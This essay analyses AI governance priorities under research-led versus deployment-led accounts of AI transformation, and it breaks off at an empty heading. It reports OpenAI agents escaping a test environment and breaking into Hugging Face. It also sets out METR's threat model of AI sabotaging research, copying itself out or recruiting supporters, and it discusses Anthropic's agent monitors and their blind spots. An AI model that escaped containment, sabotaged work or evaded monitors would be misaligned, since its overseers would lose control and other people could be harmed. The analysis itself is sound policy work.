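# What AI governance should prioritise if transformation comes from automated research, and if it comes from economic deployment

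## Two accounts of how AI would transform society

AI governance consists of the laws, institutions and company rules meant to direct the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). Much of it depends on forecasts. Many people in the field expect AI to change economies and states profoundly, but they disagree about where the change would begin. Where it begins affects what a government should monitor, whom it should regulate and what it should prepare for.

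AI's effect on society could be enormous under either account, but the two differ on where it comes from. On the research-centric account, the transformation begins inside a few frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train the most capable general AI models. AI systems take over improving AI, progress speeds up, and the effects reach the rest of the economy later. On the deployment-centric account, the transformation comes from the use of AI throughout the economy, mostly in jobs that have nothing to do with research.

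### The loop inside the developers

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give the idea its current form in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The acceleration would come from AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that improves AI systems.

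In this loop, an AI system becomes good enough to do some of a researcher's tasks, such as writing training code or designing experiments. The developer runs many copies of it, and they find better algorithms, better training data or more efficient ways to run a model. The next system is more capable or needs less computing power per copy, so the same chips can run more or better AI researchers, which then work on the system after that. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a developer can put an improved model to work almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

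To gauge the size of such a staff, they estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, tokens being the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. In one set of research tasks, models used roughly 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. At that rate, OpenAI's tokens would match the daily work of some 20 million researchers, with a factor of ten of uncertainty either way, whereas frontier companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems with expert ability, which do not yet exist, would cost the same to run as today's systems.

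More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. Economists summarise the balance between added effort and harder ideas as the returns to research effort, or r. Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that r is 1 when doubling a developer's research effort also doubles software efficiency (what a given amount of computing can achieve), and 2 when it quadruples efficiency.

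Once AI does all the research, its efficiency determines the size of the research workforce, so each efficiency gain adds research effort. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on r. If r is below 1, each improvement adds too little research effort to match the rising difficulty of research, and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate. If r is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as r stays above 1.

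In the standard model, software quality A improves at the rate A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is effective research labour, λ measures how much additional labour helps, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Under full automation, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises with A only if λ exceeds β, which means that r, the ratio of λ to β, exceeds 1.

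Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which Chan and colleagues adopt, run from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Averaged over the three fields, they imply that each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, so the next doubling would take about 3.4 months and the one after that 2.6. Within about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast, and what takes a year at today's speed would take about five weeks.

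That calculation assumes that r stays at its estimated level and that nothing else slows progress, but the estimate is imprecise. The 90% interval extends well below 1 for two of the three fields, and only the interval for language models, from 1.07 to 3.21, lies wholly above it. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers, which misses ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields and the work of people inside companies who train models without publishing. The data also come from years when computing power grew along with research, so some of the progress attributed to better software may have come from more computing power. An explosion is a real possibility given these figures, but they are a poor basis for predicting when it would happen.

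### Four frictions

Chan and colleagues list four things that counteract the loop. One is diminishing returns, which r measures. The other three could stop an acceleration even if r is above 1.

One is the supply of computing power ("compute") and data. Researchers need compute to run experiments, and the deployment-centric writers base much of their case on this need. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers get around the data shortage by letting models generate attempts and automatically checking which ones succeed. This method also suits AI research, since an AI agent can make a change and measure the result. It suits biology much less, because the test may be a slow and noisy experiment on living things.

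Tasks that resist automation could also slow progress. If AI speeds up nine steps out of ten, the tenth eventually sets the pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could produce a short burst of progress rather than an explosion. Suppose every training run needs two processes, and AI improves only one of them. As the cost of that process approaches zero, the other makes up most of the total, and further improvements to the first stop mattering. Some improvements also have low ceilings: code that already runs at half its possible efficiency can only become twice as efficient. Chan and colleagues reply that automation could outrun such bottlenecks if it spreads quickly enough from task to task, but they concede that nobody has data on which research tasks will be hard to automate.

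The last friction is the time it takes to train a model. A large training run can take three months or more, and adding many brilliant researchers would not cut that to days. Developers can improve an existing model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch, and more efficient training shortens the wait, but it is unknown how much either can reduce the delay.

### The case for broad automation

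Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the best-known economic case for the other account in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published in 2025 by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. They expect AI to transform the economy but disagree that it would do so through research.

Growth accounting divides past growth among its causes. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Privately funded R&D explains about 0.2 percentage points of that, and public R&D, which has a much smaller budget but wider benefits, explains roughly as much again. Together they account for about 0.4 points, or a fifth of the total. Around half of the growth came from capital deepening, which means giving each worker more and better equipment, and much of the remainder came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

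Ordinary labour affects output far more than R&D does. Its output elasticity is about 0.6, meaning that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, some five times the effect that Erdil and Barnett attribute to R&D. The US also spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Anyone who wants to create economic value with AI should therefore automate the work that the economy spends most on. AI companies have a private reason to do the same, because most of the benefit of a discovery goes to people other than the discoverer.

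This part of the argument is strong on where most of the economic value lies, but weaker on what would happen if research labour suddenly became abundant, since the historical record comes from a world in which human researchers were scarce and their number grew slowly. The most valuable use of AI also may not be the one that most alters the balance of power between companies or states. Erdil and Barnett have separate arguments against a research-led takeoff, which matter more to the dispute.

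One argument concerns skills. They went through fourteen tasks that make up a medical scientist's job and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six, including only one of the five most important. The rest required laboratory work, coordination with other people or long projects. They argue that by the time AI can do all of that, it will already have taken over many jobs that are more routine. This is persuasive for medicine. But AI research is done almost entirely on computers, with clear measures of success and an employer who knows the job intimately, and Chan and colleagues think it may well be automated before most other work for those reasons. By Anthropic's own count, AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, which is at least some evidence that AI engineering has been automated early, although writing code is only part of a researcher's job.

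Erdil and Barnett also challenge the loop directly. They say a software-only explosion would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input to software progress. But researchers also need experiments, and experiments need compute. The outcome therefore depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers' effort and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, plentiful researchers can make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, scarce compute puts a ceiling on progress however many researchers a developer adds. No good estimate existed for AI research, so they borrowed one of 0.7 from studies of labour and capital in US manufacturing. At that value, they wrote, an explosion would fizzle out before software became ten times more efficient.

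They instead expect a "general automation explosion". Developers keep building more computing infrastructure, AI takes on more kinds of tasks, and waves of job displacement change public opinion well before any burst of scientific progress. Eventually AI outperforms people at nearly all economically valuable work, and growth speeds up, perhaps to ten times today's rate or more.

### Can researchers stand in for compute?

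Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought had already co-written an early version of the research-centric case, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He answered the 0.7 argument in another Forethought paper, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

Davidson calculates that if compute is held fixed, and compute and research labour are given equal weight, the elasticity of about 0.7 borrowed from factory data means that AI software could never improve more than about six times faster than today, even with an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers. He finds that hard to believe. Such researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, design better ones and tune every layer of the software, and most of these options have no real equivalent in a washing-machine factory. The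 factory estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several factors of ten. And they measure the effect of hiring more workers, not the effect of workers becoming cleverer and thinking faster.

Davidson adds that experiments are the scarce input, and that more efficient algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative, and that these need more compute as the models grow. Davidson replies that such experiments have become much scarcer over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

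It is a good reply to the specific number, but it falls well short of showing that an explosion will happen, and Davidson doesn't claim that one will. He gives a 10–40% chance to a very large explosion, in which effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity directly. They used data on headcount, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine how each firm's mix of compute and staff responded as compute became cheaper relative to wages. When they treated raw compute as the input, the elasticity was 2.58, which implies that researchers can readily replace compute. When they counted near-frontier experiments instead, it was about zero, which implies that researchers can hardly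 replace them. If the second estimate is right, an intelligence explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as the field advances. Human researchers could then set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu think implausible.

The outcome of the dispute depends on which version is right, and 27 data points from four firms are too few to show that. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that the ratio of research compute to training compute was the same at every firm in every year. If the ratio varied, the second estimate could be far off.

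If the elasticity is exactly 1, a middle position, Ho and Whitfill calculate that compute's large share of research spending cuts every estimate of r by a factor of three. The highest central estimate then falls from 1.9 to about 0.6, and progress from the loop fades. Davidson considered the same case but judged the returns "comfortably good enough" for an explosion. Ho and Whitfill want experiments to resolve the question, such as randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much each group discovers.

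### Normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also emphasise deployment, but they expect a very different future from Erdil and Barnett. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they argue that AI will change society over decades, at a pace people and institutions set, and that people will stay in control of it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

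Their argument depends on separating four things that talk of "AI progress" runs together:

- Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models.
- Innovation is the development of products and applications that use those methods.
- Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a technology.
- Diffusion is the social process by which that use spreads through firms, institutions and households, often with changes to organisations, habits and laws along the way.

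Each has its own speed limit. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours because it could play against itself millions of times at no risk. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice, but this took over two decades because every round happened on real roads. Many people can also adopt a technology but use it little. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

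Diffusion is slower still, and electricity is the standard example. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in the productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from installing it until they rebuilt their factories around the production line, which also meant new ways of organising, hiring and training workers.

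However fast a research loop ran, most of society could therefore still change at its usual speed. Narayanan and Kapoor say so explicitly. They allow that self-improvement in methods may be possible, but they expect automation to increase gradually, with no single decisive moment. They also expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, and they base their policy programme of resilience on this picture.

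The speed limits are well documented for products that people have to buy, trust and fit into their work. They constrain a company less when it uses its own systems internally. Chan and colleagues recount that in July 2026, when about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents took part in a cybersecurity evaluation, some of them escaped their test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. No customer had to adopt the agents for this to happen. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, and governments may have strong reasons to adopt it quickly.

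Members of the deployment-centric camp agree on where change happens but disagree on nearly everything else. Erdil and Barnett expect machines to do almost all valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will move to tasks that machines do not yet do, including tasks nobody has thought of. A labour ministry planning for deployment would need to know which of these outcomes it was planning for.

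### How soon, and how large

Whether AI would transform society through automated research or through economic deployment is a separate question from how soon and how much society would change. People often conflate the two, and those who hold the research-centric account do tend to expect faster and larger change than those who hold the deployment-centric account.

Erdil and Barnett wrote their case together, but according to an unverified *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil put transformative growth 30 to 35 or more years away and Barnett 10 to 15. Estimates of the size of the change also vary among people who take the research loop seriously. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, give about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance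 that it would compress more than ten.

Even a forecast that includes automated research can predict slow change. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy that gradually automates the production of ideas as well as goods. Growth accelerates for at least 75 years, yet output is only 4% higher than it would otherwise have been by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060. The paper attributes this to "weak links", a version of the familiar bottleneck argument applied to a whole economy. When every task is necessary, the tasks still done by slowly improving humans limit total output. The draft is very preliminary and uses ChatGPT's answers to estimate how much work has been automated, so the percentages deserve little weight.

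Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities that help with AI research from broad ones that raise economic output. AI could become far better at optimising algorithms, where answers are easy to check, while improving much more slowly at work where success is hard to measure. AI research could then accelerate rapidly with little change in most offices. The two processes can also reinforce each other. When a developer sells AI to ordinary businesses, the revenue pays for more chips, which are used for training and research. Cunningham and colleagues regard it as self-evident that this economic loop is already under way within individual companies.

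### Where matters stand in late 2026

Research automation is rising by AI developers' own measures. Anthropic reports that the share of its R&D work done by AI with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. More automation does not necessarily mean faster progress, because a company can automate most of its coding and still have to wait for experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to check for acceleration. They ask whether AI progress could speed up with no growth in outside inputs such as human staff and training compute, a condition they call self-sustaining acceleration. They estimate that this requires each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model ability, to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9% since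 coding agents arrived, which is below the threshold but rising. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and engineers' reports of their own speed-up are weak evidence, so the gap could be wider or narrower than estimated. Chan and colleagues accept that the threshold has not been reached but think newer systems are probably getting close.

The pace of new models would not be enough to tell which account is right. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a theoretical paper, derives a "reproduction number" for AI progress, similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to further improvements that add up to more than the original. In that model, the number can pass 1 before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1, for instance because developers are spending more on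 compute. The way developers divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI researchers would be better evidence, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these.

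## How a forecast is supposed to settle a policy priority

Knowing which account is true would still not tell a government what to do first. A forecast that change will begin inside a few developers gives a reason to concentrate on those developers only if several other things are true as well. The same goes for a forecast that it will begin in ordinary workplaces. Written out, the inference has four premises:

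1. The transformation starts in a certain place, either inside frontier developers or wherever people put AI to use.
2. The most serious harms start in the same place.
3. The information and the means to prevent those harms are there too.
4. There is time to act after the first signs of trouble.

If all four hold, governance should concentrate on that place.

Narayanan and Kapoor almost say this outright. In a follow-up to their essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, which gives individuals and institutions many opportunities to influence the outcome. They conclude that efforts should focus on deployment. Chan and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue for focusing on developers. They expect automated research to weaken human control over AI, and note that much of the relevant data exists only inside the companies.

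### Where the change starts

The dispute over where the transformation starts is partly about how much of AI's economic value would come from research and how much from other uses. In their Epoch AI article, Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology able to automate all R&D, and used for nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. They deny only that research would be its most valuable use. Growth that much faster would be a historic change, so a government that accepted their whole argument would still have reason to care about automated research.

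Evidence may also come too late to settle the matter. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of AI developers, officials and academics at which both sceptics and those who expect fast progress could explain away contrary evidence. If a model struggles to operate a mouse and keyboard, sceptics can see this as evidence of limited general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress can blame the software tools and predict that better ones will soon fix this. If AI takes over more research tasks, those who expect fast progress see momentum, while sceptics see the easy tasks running out. A government that waits for the experts to agree on the starting point may have to choose its priorities after the change has begun.

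### The source of value and the source of danger

The weakest step is inferring where harm will start from where change starts. Erdil and Barnett compared how much labour and research add to economic output, but the danger of an AI system depends on what it can do, who controls it and whether anyone could stop it. A laboratory that studies deadly viruses adds almost nothing to GDP, but nobody would use that to decide how well to guard it. Erdil and Barnett could be right that most of AI's value will come from ordinary work, and the gravest risks could still come from a few systems inside one developer.

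A transformation that starts with automated research can also call for work outside the developers. Chan and colleagues worry about an intelligence explosion that begins inside a developer, but several of the harms they list would happen elsewhere, including cyberattacks, biological attacks and disruption of the labour market. One of their three policy priorities is therefore to help society adapt, and much of that work lies outside the developers.

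Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish their economic argument from their safety argument. The economic argument is that better models will not remove the barriers to adoption. The safety argument is that people can keep AI under control without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals. They say in the newsletter that the two overlap so little that a reader can consistently accept one and reject the other. A finance ministry convinced by their account of slow adoption would therefore still need a separate reason to leave developers unregulated.

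### Can a model do harm before its release?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor trace AI's benefits and risks mainly to deployment, and conclude that the speed of progress in AI methods does not directly affect AI's impacts. Their best example is misuse. A criminal planning a phishing attack, which tricks someone with a fraudulent message, might use AI to scan public profiles, pick targets and write a convincing email. None of these requests is malicious in itself, and the model has no information that would show whether the email is for fraud or marketing. The most effective defences are downstream of the model, in email filters, browsers and staff training.

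They also think organisations would catch misalignment, meaning an AI system acting against the intentions of its developer or user, before it became catastrophic. A system would have to behave well where mistakes do little harm before anyone trusted it with important decisions. In their example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before then.

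*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by the nonprofit model evaluator METR, challenges the comparison of AI models with ordinary products. Companies crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before sale because the main risk is to the customer. A powerful AI model can endanger people who never use it, and METR identifies three ways this could happen before release. Thieves could steal the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, and use the model to do harm. Employees could secretly misuse it. Or the AI system could pursue unintended goals, perhaps even during training, by sabotaging research, copying itself out of the company's computers or recruiting human supporters.

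The risk of theft is particularly hard to remove. A developer can end the dangers of public or internal use by stopping that use, but someone could steal the model for as long as its weights exist. METR still considers testing before release necessary. It also wants developers to forecast dangerous capabilities before training, test for them before widespread internal use, keep the weights under strong security, and monitor internal systems.

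Narayanan and Kapoor treat model theft as one of several shocks that a society must be able to absorb, along with the public release of a powerful model's weights, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. If attackers will soon have a comparable model anyway, guarding one copy delays them only briefly. This argument is good when the stolen model is slightly ahead of the rest, but much weaker when it is far ahead, because defenders would face an attacker with better tools than their own. Toner and colleagues expect automated research to widen the gap between the leading models and the rest.

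On misalignment, the best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the gradual process of earning trust they describe may not operate inside a developer. A hospital that wants to use AI has to deal with medical regulators, liability law and cautious doctors, but a developer racing its rivals can give a new agent access to its code and computers as soon as training ends. AI systems can also cause harm before anyone trusts them with an important job, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

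Narayanan and Kapoor could respond that a developer using its own agents is deploying them. The controls they recommend elsewhere, such as giving a system only the access its task requires and stopping it automatically when it crosses a safety limit, would apply there too. This response is fair, and it would let them keep the claim that risks arise from deployment. But they would also be conceding METR's practical point, because deployment would then begin inside the developer, before any customer has seen the model.

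Researchers also disagree about whether such controls would be enough. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects the idea that control is sufficient without alignment. The same group produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research quickly leads to AI far beyond human ability.

The two sides agree on more of the practical advice than this suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who worked on *AI 2027*. All five agree that rapid capability gains in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. They also want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and they want independent auditors to evaluate systems during training as well as at the end.

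METR is right that a model can do serious harm before release, and a rule that applies only from release would miss it. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that some harms, such as mass job losses or biased decisions across an entire industry, require many users. Neither point establishes which harms are gravest. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, because the true risk may be zero, and they give more weight to inequality and the erosion of democracy. They admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. A government would do better to ask where each harm would begin than to look for a single starting point for all of them.

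### Remedies and warning time

A harm that starts in one place may have its remedy in another. A terrorist might use a developer's model to help design a virus, but Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defence at the point where people buy and screen dangerous biological materials. Chan and colleagues also call for better medical countermeasures.

Narayanan and Kapoor find that researchers know very little about how attackers use AI, and they acknowledge that use of AI may be easier to monitor when models are proprietary. Some of the best evidence about deployment could therefore be on developers' servers, and even a regulator who cared only about deployment would need to ask developers for it.

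The accounts differ most on how much time governments would have to respond. Erdil and Barnett's waves of automation and Narayanan and Kapoor's decades of adjustment would both give governments plenty of warning, though governments could waste it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with social media. When a self-driving car crashes, it is fairly clear what failed and whose product it was. Researchers still disagree about what recommendation algorithms have done to society, and regulators have been slow to act.

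A research-led transformation might come without public warning. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI research accelerates in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the company and suddenly have a very large impact. Chan and colleagues think events would outpace normal policymaking, so governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. Their case for focusing on developers still holds if there is no time to react, but governments would then need to have the rules, powers and staff ready beforehand.

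### Three hard cases

A developer might automate its research and quickly build very capable systems, while the rest of the economy takes decades to adopt them. Narayanan thinks something like this could happen. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of his keynote to machine-learning researchers, separates four achievements that people often conflate: AI that improves itself, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He thinks none implies the others. AI could improve itself in a laboratory without immediately putting people out of work, since a new medical treatment, for instance, may still need 10 to 15 years of trials. Toner and colleagues add that AI trained to do AI research may lack the data to do other jobs well, and that the resulting lag could give governments time to respond.

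That lag would help a labour ministry a great deal, but it could be the most dangerous period for a security agency. One company would have systems far ahead of anyone else's, which outsiders would want to steal and insiders could misuse, while employment figures showed nothing unusual. Slow adoption elsewhere would not protect anyone from agents already running on the developer's own computers. Governments would need to watch the developer closely even if Narayanan and Kapoor were entirely right about the economy.

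Suppose that AI takes over ordinary work quickly, but a shortage of computing power prevents an intelligence explosion. Most of the immediate harm would fall on people who lost jobs or bargaining power, and inspectors at AI developers could do little for them. A government that had prepared only for an explosion would have neglected its most urgent problem.

The developers would still be a source of danger, though. METR's argument applies to any model that is worth stealing, open to misuse by insiders or able to act on unintended goals, with or without an intelligence explosion. Erdil and Barnett expect models to keep improving in either case. Without an explosion, the danger inside developers would probably grow more slowly, which would leave more time to improve security.

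Coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software largely on their own, are hard to assign to either account because they are both a mass-market product and a main tool of AI research. Anthropic sells one, Claude Code, and its own security engineers use it to trace certain faults about three times as fast as they could by hand, according to a company description quoted by Toner and colleagues. An employee of a frontier developer told their workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand environments for training future models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes coding agents as a stage in how the company builds its Claude models, and warns that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control.

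Narayanan uses the same agents as evidence of slow economic change. He says that coding and debugging were perhaps a third of a software engineer's work before agents, and that agents have not reduced the time spent deciding what to build or taking responsibility for the result. When he and his colleagues looked into layoffs that companies had blamed on AI, they found that the company was under financial pressure in every case.

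A law that divided AI products into research tools and workplace tools could not classify a coding agent, which can be either. A rule that took effect at public release would also miss some of the most important uses, because researchers often work with new models before the public can. It is better to regulate according to what the agent is doing. At a bank, it might edit payment software under the bank's usual checks, while at an AI developer it might help build the next agent. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer regulating the use of AI to regulating its development, but when an agent is used to develop AI, their own principle would lead a regulator to oversee its use inside AI developers.

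When all four premises hold, each account yields a fairly clear set of priorities. When one fails, those priorities change:

| | Research-centric account | Deployment-centric account |
|---|---|---|
| All four premises hold | Oversee research, security and internal use at frontier developers | Regulate particular uses, strengthen defences and support displaced workers |
| The transformation starts elsewhere | Keep guarding against danger at developers, but bring labour policy forward | Keep rules for particular uses, but prepare for much faster gains in capability |
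| The gravest harms start elsewhere | Move effort to likely targets and affected workers | Add security and oversight before release |
| The information or means are elsewhere | Work with the institutions that can block an attack or limit its damage | Obtain evidence about use from developers |
| There is too little time after the first signs | Prepare limits and emergency powers in advance | Build defences and income support before the disruption |

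## What outsiders can know about research inside developers

If AI progress speeds up inside a few companies, a government first needs a way to find out. Limits on automated research, emergency plans and tighter security all depend on someone outside the company knowing roughly how far automation has gone. Chan and colleagues therefore make visibility the first of their three policy priorities. They use the term to mean what outsiders can reliably know about a developer's systems and research.

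Research inside developers is hard for outsiders to see because developers use their best models internally before releasing them, and the records that would show an acceleration are commercially valuable. RAND's *How AI Can Automate AI Research and Development* (2024) warned, when the effects of automation were still minor, that it would be hard to track from outside because companies guard their proprietary knowledge.

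In 2026, a careful observer with all the public data could have missed an acceleration in AI progress at Anthropic. In November the evaluator METR published the results of an 11-week investigation there. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the speed-up came from AI systems Anthropic had not released. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at released models could have argued that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

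### What would be worth measuring

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held the closed-door workshop that Toner and colleagues describe in their January 2026 report. It lasted a day and a half in July 2025 and included AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts from frontier developers, government, universities and civil society. The participants doubted that new data would settle their disagreement about how far automation would go, but agreed that the data was well worth collecting.

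They proposed three kinds of indicator. The first covers broad abilities that a system would need before it could automate research, such as finishing tasks that take people months, or handling "messy" tasks with vague instructions and no clear measure of success. The second consists of benchmarks, standard tests of the skills that AI research uses. These form a ladder from engineering, through running experiments and having ideas, to setting a research strategy. The third is evidence of what is happening inside the companies. Toner and colleagues marked the indicators that seemed especially feasible to collect now and those that seemed especially valuable:

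| Kind of evidence | Feasible and valuable | Feasible only | Valuable only | Neither mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad abilities | Completing long tasks | | Messy tasks; learning new facts and skills on the fly | |
| AI research benchmarks | | Engineering; running experiments | | Ideas; strategy and leadership |
| Signs inside companies | Pace of AI research progress; researchers' impressions | Gap between internal and released models | Size and sophistication of tasks given to AI | Division of R&D spending; hiring patterns; changes in what research involves |

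Only three indicators earned both marks, and the data for two of them has to come from developers. The third, the length of task a model can complete, is already hard to use. METR runs the best-known measure, and Anthropic noted in June 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was "at the upper end" of what METR could assess without new tasks.

Benchmarks can give early warning because a model usually has an ability before a company reorganises its work to use it. But the workshop's participants knew of no benchmarks for the two highest rungs of the ladder. A realistic test of research strategy would need a developer's code, datasets and records of past experiments. Companies keep most of this material secret, and anything they publish may end up in a model's training data, which would spoil the test. Full automation requires reaching the highest rungs, so outsiders might see little evidence of progress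 on those rungs until shortly before full automation arrived. As a partial substitute, Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly models climb the lower rungs.

Signs inside companies tend to come later, because a developer has to trust a model and hand over work to it before the change appears in the company's records. Hiring changes later still. If AI took over research quickly, human researchers could be sidelined while still on the payroll, and employment figures would look normal. A delay of a few months could be very harmful in an intelligence explosion, though it does little harm if progress is steady.

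The workshop did not score the division of R&D spending, but Chan and colleagues want this data because it is needed to better estimate the returns to research effort. A regulator who knew only how much research AI was doing could not tell whether progress was likely to speed up or slow down.

### What the developers publish

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised in May 2026 to publish more detail about how AI tools had sped up its own work. Its R&D Automation Index followed in September. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

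Anthropic reported that 26% of its AI research and development was at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, makes clear that this 26% is part of the more than 90% of the work on which AI at least collaborated. Claude did not reach AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

Anthropic produced these numbers by going through Slack messages and other internal records and having its own models rate the work. The models might credit AI with too much or too little, and outsiders can't check this without the records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

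Even with perfect ratings, the index would measure only how much of the work AI leads, and the remaining 74% could include the few decisions that determine how fast the company moves. The cut-off between levels may also exaggerate the speed of the change. If a lot of work was just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have raised much of it to AL4 by August. The rise is still too large to dismiss, and the figures would be more informative if Anthropic also published them for each type of research task.

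Anthropic also released figures on how it oversees its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human. The figures show how little of the work people see, but not how well the monitors perform, because a low block rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot.

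OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published eleven days before Anthropic's index, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

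By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. This measures running time, so hours an agent spends on a dead end count as much as hours spent finding a better algorithm. Ranked by agent use, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI points out that it also had much more compute.

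The evidence on what agents can finish alone is less impressive. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. "Intern" is a fair word for a system that needs this much help, but outsiders can learn little from the label about how much faster OpenAI's research is going. The company expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity.

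Nobody can tell from Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures which company has automated more of its research. Anthropic reports the share of work that AI leads, while OpenAI reports running time, spending and success on tasks. Each company also chose its measures after seeing its own data.

### From activity to speed

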